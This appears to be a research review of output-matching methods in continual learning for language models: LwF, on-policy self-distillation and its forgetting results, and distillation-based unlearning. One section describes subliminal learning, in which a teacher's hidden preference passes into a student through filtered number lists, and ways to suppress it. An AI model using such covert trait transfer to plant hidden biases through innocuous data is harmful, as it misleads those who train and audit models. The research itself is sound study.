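LwF uses output matching to preserve performance on the old task and labels to train the model on the new one. Several language-model methods from 2026 use output matching to train on the new task as well. The teacher is a copy of the same model with extra information in its prompt. These methods are meant to limit forgetting, because matching such a teacher should require only small changes to the student.

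Even when a large vocabulary removes the last layer's null space, the outputs can change only slightly while the earlier layers change more.

### One update of on-policy self-distillation

The usual way to teach a language model a skill is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce written demonstrations. The demonstrations may differ in style and format from anything the model would generate, so training can also change many output probabilities that have little to do with the skill.

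Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train the model on its own answers instead. This makes the method "on-policy". The teacher starts with the student's weights, but its prompt also contains a demonstration. Unlike the teacher in LwF, it usually changes during training. One update runs as follows:

1. Pick a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$.
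2. Give the student only $x$ and let it generate an answer $y$.
3. Give the teacher $x$, $c$ and the student's answer. At each position, compute the probability it assigns to every possible next token. The teacher generates no text of its own.
4. Compare the two models' probabilities at each position and update the student's weights $\theta$.
5. Move the teacher's weights $\phi$ slightly towards the student's, so that $\phi$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\phi + \alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05.

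If $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $t$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method from it but found that forward KL, the order LwF uses, worked better in practice.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use a closely related method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, where the teacher's extra information is feedback on the student's answer. In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the student generates a range ending at `n + 1`. The feedback is that $n$ should not be included. With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher's predictions differ from the student's only at the few tokens that need to change.

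Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.8 to `+` and 0.2 to a closing bracket after `n`, while the teacher assigns 0.1 and 0.9. With forward KL, the gradient on the two logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, $(0.7, -0.7)$, so gradient descent lowers the logit for `+` and raises the bracket's. With reverse KL, the gradient is $(0.57, -0.57)$.

The loss contains no old-task data and no comparison of features. Any retention has to come from how little the training changes.

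### Early evidence of retention

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on chemistry questions, calls to software tools or medical questions. They also tested it on six older benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The table gives accuracy on each new task and the average on the older benchmarks.

| | Chemistry | Old | Tool use | Old | Medicine | Old |
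|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then restoration | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot less than fine-tuned models on all three tasks. However, accuracy at following format instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after the chemistry training, a sizeable loss that the average obscures. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while under fine-tuning, performance on each task fell once training on the next began.

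The method in the restoration row is the closest to LwF. After fine-tuning, the model generates text from general prompts and is trained to match the original model's probabilities on that text. This recovered 2 to 8 points on the old benchmarks while barely reducing performance on the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the retention to how close the teacher stays to the original model. On the tool-use task, the KL divergence from the original was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 for the fine-tuned model. The method needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. With a three-billion-parameter model, it did worse on chemistry than fine-tuning. The method also took about four times as long to train as fine-tuning.

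Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers per question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. They also fine-tuned the model on the teacher's correct answers.

| | Programming (new) | Format instructions | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Knowledge and reasoning | Average of old |
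|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

Self-distillation lost 1.1 points on the old tasks and GRPO lost 1.7. A gap of 0.6 points without error ranges is weak evidence that self-distillation forgets less than reinforcement learning. But the result shows that self-distillation can learn a good deal more than GRPO on one task while forgetting a similar amount.

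### Failure over a longer sequence

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same form of self-distillation to four tasks in sequence: mathematics, science, tool use and programming. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation outperformed GRPO on the early tasks, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics against GRPO's 44.7%, and 65.7% on science against 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, its accuracy had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics and was 9.9% in tool use, where the model had scored 48.9% before any of this training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished with higher accuracy than the original model in every category.

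The comparison is uneven. In the settings Wang and colleagues list for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, self-distillation used a learning rate ten times GRPO's. They took the learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, so each method ran roughly as its users would run it. But the higher rate alone could explain some of self-distillation's faster learning and greater forgetting.

Wang and colleagues put the blame on the teacher's extra information. A teacher with one particular solution in its prompt favours that solution's steps and format, even when other answers are just as good. Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one:

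| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Smallest change that gives 80% success | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Teacher with answer B in its prompt | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.03 |

The smallest change keeps the original 3-to-1 ratio between the correct answers. Rewarding correctness creates no pressure to change that ratio, while matching the teacher reverses it. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher's divergence from the original model exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence between the last two rows, which is 0.70 here.

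The theorem doesn't prove that GRPO achieves the minimum. Wang and colleagues also have to assume that a larger divergence on the new task causes more forgetting, which they base on earlier experiments.

### Testing the suspected causes

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested the effect of the extra information more directly, using models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-1.7B began with an average accuracy of 37.2% on three mathematics competitions. Training it to match a larger teacher that received only the question raised its accuracy to 39.2%. Accuracy fell to 35.0% when the larger teacher also received the solution, and to 30.8% when the teacher was a copy of the student that had received the solution.

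All five reasoning models trained with self-distillation on full solutions lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The loss appeared mainly when the models could generate long answers. A teacher with the solution in its prompt gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come before a correction. The students then checked their work and changed their approach less often, although they had no solution in their prompts. Output matching can therefore teach a habit that displaces an existing ability, even when the training task and that ability are both mathematical.

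*OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) kept the distillation method fixed and varied the teacher. It trained five Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on seven other benchmarks. The table gives the changes in Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in points.

| Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| Matching the fine-tuned model | +13.02 | −4.14 |
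| Reinforcement learning | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| Matching the model trained by reinforcement learning | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Matching a larger model with no further training | +0.24 | −1.05 |
| Matching itself with a solution in the prompt | −3.01 | −0.05 |

Every distilled student trained on text it had generated, yet retention ranged from a slight gain to a loss of four points. Training on the student's own text is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The student in the last row forgot almost nothing, but it also learned nothing, so its result is weak evidence that the method can learn without forgetting.

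The OPDArena results suggest that students pick up their teacher's response habits along with its skill. The fine-tuned teachers often began answers with words such as "Okay", which the students rarely used. Ignoring the distillation loss at the first token raised the students' final accuracy in mathematics by an average of 3.4 points. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that some of their student models began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text.

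Across checkpoints, forgetting correlated more consistently with changes in the models' predictions on other tasks than with changes in their predictions on mathematics. This weakens the link Wang and colleagues draw between divergence on the new task and forgetting on other tasks.

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of the method's settings, with 1,200 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. They varied the source of the training text, how fast the teacher follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. Two of their five tasks contradicted what the models had already learned, such as doing arithmetic in base nine without being told to.

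- Text generated by the teacher instead of the student changed retention by less than a point at the median. On the contradictory tasks it improved learning by about 8 points.
- A moving teacher helped the student learn up to a certain speed and then hurt. The best speed depended on the task and the model. At the fastest speed, Qwen ended at or below its untrained accuracy on every task in the main comparison.
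- Reverse KL retained about half a point more than forward KL on Qwen. On Ministral, forward KL retained more.

These results help explain why the earlier studies disagree about moving teachers. They also cast doubt on the idea that generating text with the student is what protects old abilities. Most self-distillation settings still retained more than supervised fine-tuning did at the same new-task accuracy. But fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy on most tasks, though it usually lost 3 to 21 points on the old benchmarks in doing so.

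### Benchmark scores and internal changes

These studies mostly measure benchmark scores, which can fall even when a model keeps the knowledge it needs, as happened with Zheng and colleagues' biography model.

In a small theoretical model by Zuin and colleagues, training updates only the head, so the hidden features never change. The model still reproduces the main trends in the scores from their language-model experiments. Those trends could therefore arise without any feature forgetting, although the small model doesn't show that they did.

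Wang and colleagues also found that self-distillation changed the main directions of the weight matrices more than GRPO did. After the mathematics training, they kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix and halved the size of those changes. Accuracy on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 56.4% to 50.2%. Part of the forgetting was evidently reversible without retraining. They also measured how far the model's written answers had shifted in meaning, but neither this nor the weight analysis shows what happened to the features of a fixed input.

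In OPDArena, Xu and colleagues found that a Qwen3-4B student came close to the predictions of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, but its weights stayed far from the teacher's, even though both had started from the same model. Similar predictions and a shared starting model therefore don't guarantee similar weights.

Unlike Jin and colleagues' work with RoBERTa, none of these comparisons tests an output loss against a feature loss. Two other lines of research are more directly relevant to what output matching does inside a model, because they test whether the student's starting weights matter.

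### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the experimenter prompts a model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A copy of the model without the prompt then trains on the lists, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only between models with the same initial weights.

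A first-order calculation, which is accurate for small changes in the weights, shows why a shared start could matter. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared difference between the logits, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

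$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\Delta$$

Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student's step points partly towards the teacher's change if that change affects the logits on the training inputs at all, and no choice of inputs makes it point away. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step that strengthened a preference for cats, the student's step will also strengthen that preference or, to first order, leave it unchanged. Matching probabilities instead of logits gives the same result, with different weights on the logits.

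In a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, the logit on number lists is $u+v$ and the logit for "cat" is $u$. The teacher and student both start at $(0,0)$, and the teacher moves to $(1,0)$, which raises both its logits to 1. A student trained to match only the number logit moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so its logit for "cat" rises to 0.5. It acquires half the teacher's preference for "cat" without any training on cats, though its weights still differ from the teacher's. But a student that starts at $(-1,2)$ already has a number logit of 1, so it receives no gradient and its logit for "cat" stays at −1.

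The calculation gives the direction of the student's step but not its size, which could be negligible. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the experiments with prompted teachers, only the prompt differs, so the argument applies only if the prompt affects the outputs roughly as a small change in the weights would. On-policy self-distillation depends on a similar condition, since the student has to reproduce the effect of a prompt by changing its weights.

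Nief and colleagues found that the transfer is fragile. Most of their experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update to each matrix. The update's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the rate rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, the rate also fell to 12.9% when they tested the model without the standard prompt used in training.

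They also copied hidden activations from the first half of the layers of a model with the learned preference into the original model, and this recreated the preference. The numbers had therefore affected early layers, although the training data constrained only the outputs.

Yanagisawa and colleagues suppressed the transfer with a loss much like LwF's. As the student trained on the biased teacher's data, it was penalized for departing from the original model's probabilities on the same data, at $T=2$. The penalty was strongest early in training and faded to zero. Across five models, it cut the average rise in the probability of the target animal from 3.0 points to 0.2 with number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with worked mathematics problems. The average gain in mathematics was 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it.

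In this case, output matching on new data protected the model's behaviour on unrelated questions. A penalty applied only late in training worked less well than one applied early.

### Copied and random starting weights

Machine unlearning tries to remove an ability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to match the right outputs also removes the ability inside the network. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

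Both students matched the oracle's outputs very closely. Lee and colleagues then trained the students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace. The same pattern appeared when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

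The copied student had evidently kept something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. Output matching had not removed it or transferred it to the random student. Relearning speed doesn't show what the copied student kept, which could have been features specific to Korean or just weights from which Korean was easier to learn.

In practice no oracle is available, so Lee and colleagues also used existing unlearning methods to suppress the ability and then distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. This again slowed relearning, in some cases to nearly the pace of a model that had never learned the ability. Their method, UNDO, avoids a full restart. It shrinks the suppressed model's weights, adds random noise, and then repairs the damage by training the model to match the outputs the suppressed model gave before the damage. More damage makes relearning slower but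 takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

### Why continual learning is closer to the copied case

A continual learner also starts as a copy of its teacher, with features that don't show in the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues' experiment with a student copied from its teacher shows that such hidden abilities can survive a long period of output matching. Their results with a randomly initialized student suggest that output matching would not restore these abilities once they were lost.

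The first-order calculation also suggests how LwF might protect features. Suppose training on the new task has moved the student's weights by $d$ from the teacher's. The distillation loss then contributes a step of

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]d$$

which pulls the weights back towards the teacher's along the directions that affect the old outputs. Because the shared layers' weights influence many features at once, the pull could also preserve features that the old labels never required. This might be one reason why LwF retained so much in Hess and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested that explanation there.

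The analogy with subliminal learning breaks down because the loss there gives the student something it lacks, whereas a student in continual learning lacks nothing at the start and the loss can only resist changes that the new task causes. Subliminal transfer also vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, as LwF normally does, so the effect on unrelated behaviour may be weak in practice.

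The unlearning experiment also differs from continual learning in image networks. Lee and colleagues' copied student had to stop showing an ability, but it had no new task that needed the same features. Image networks in continual learning do have such tasks, and Hess and colleagues found that learning them overwrote most of what was specific to an earlier task.

The shared starting point also matters less over a long sequence of tasks, as LwF's errors can build up with each change of teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, a moving teacher follows the student within a single task, which weakens the pull towards the original weights. A frozen teacher avoids this but still changes the student, because its prompt contains information that the student's does not.

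UNDO's noise could be used to measure how much retention depends on the copied weights. An experimenter could add different amounts of noise to the student before LwF training, repair its old outputs by distillation, and then use linear probes to test for information that the old labels never required. If probe accuracy fell as the noise increased while the old outputs stayed the same, this would suggest that the copied weights retain that information and that the output loss alone cannot restore it.
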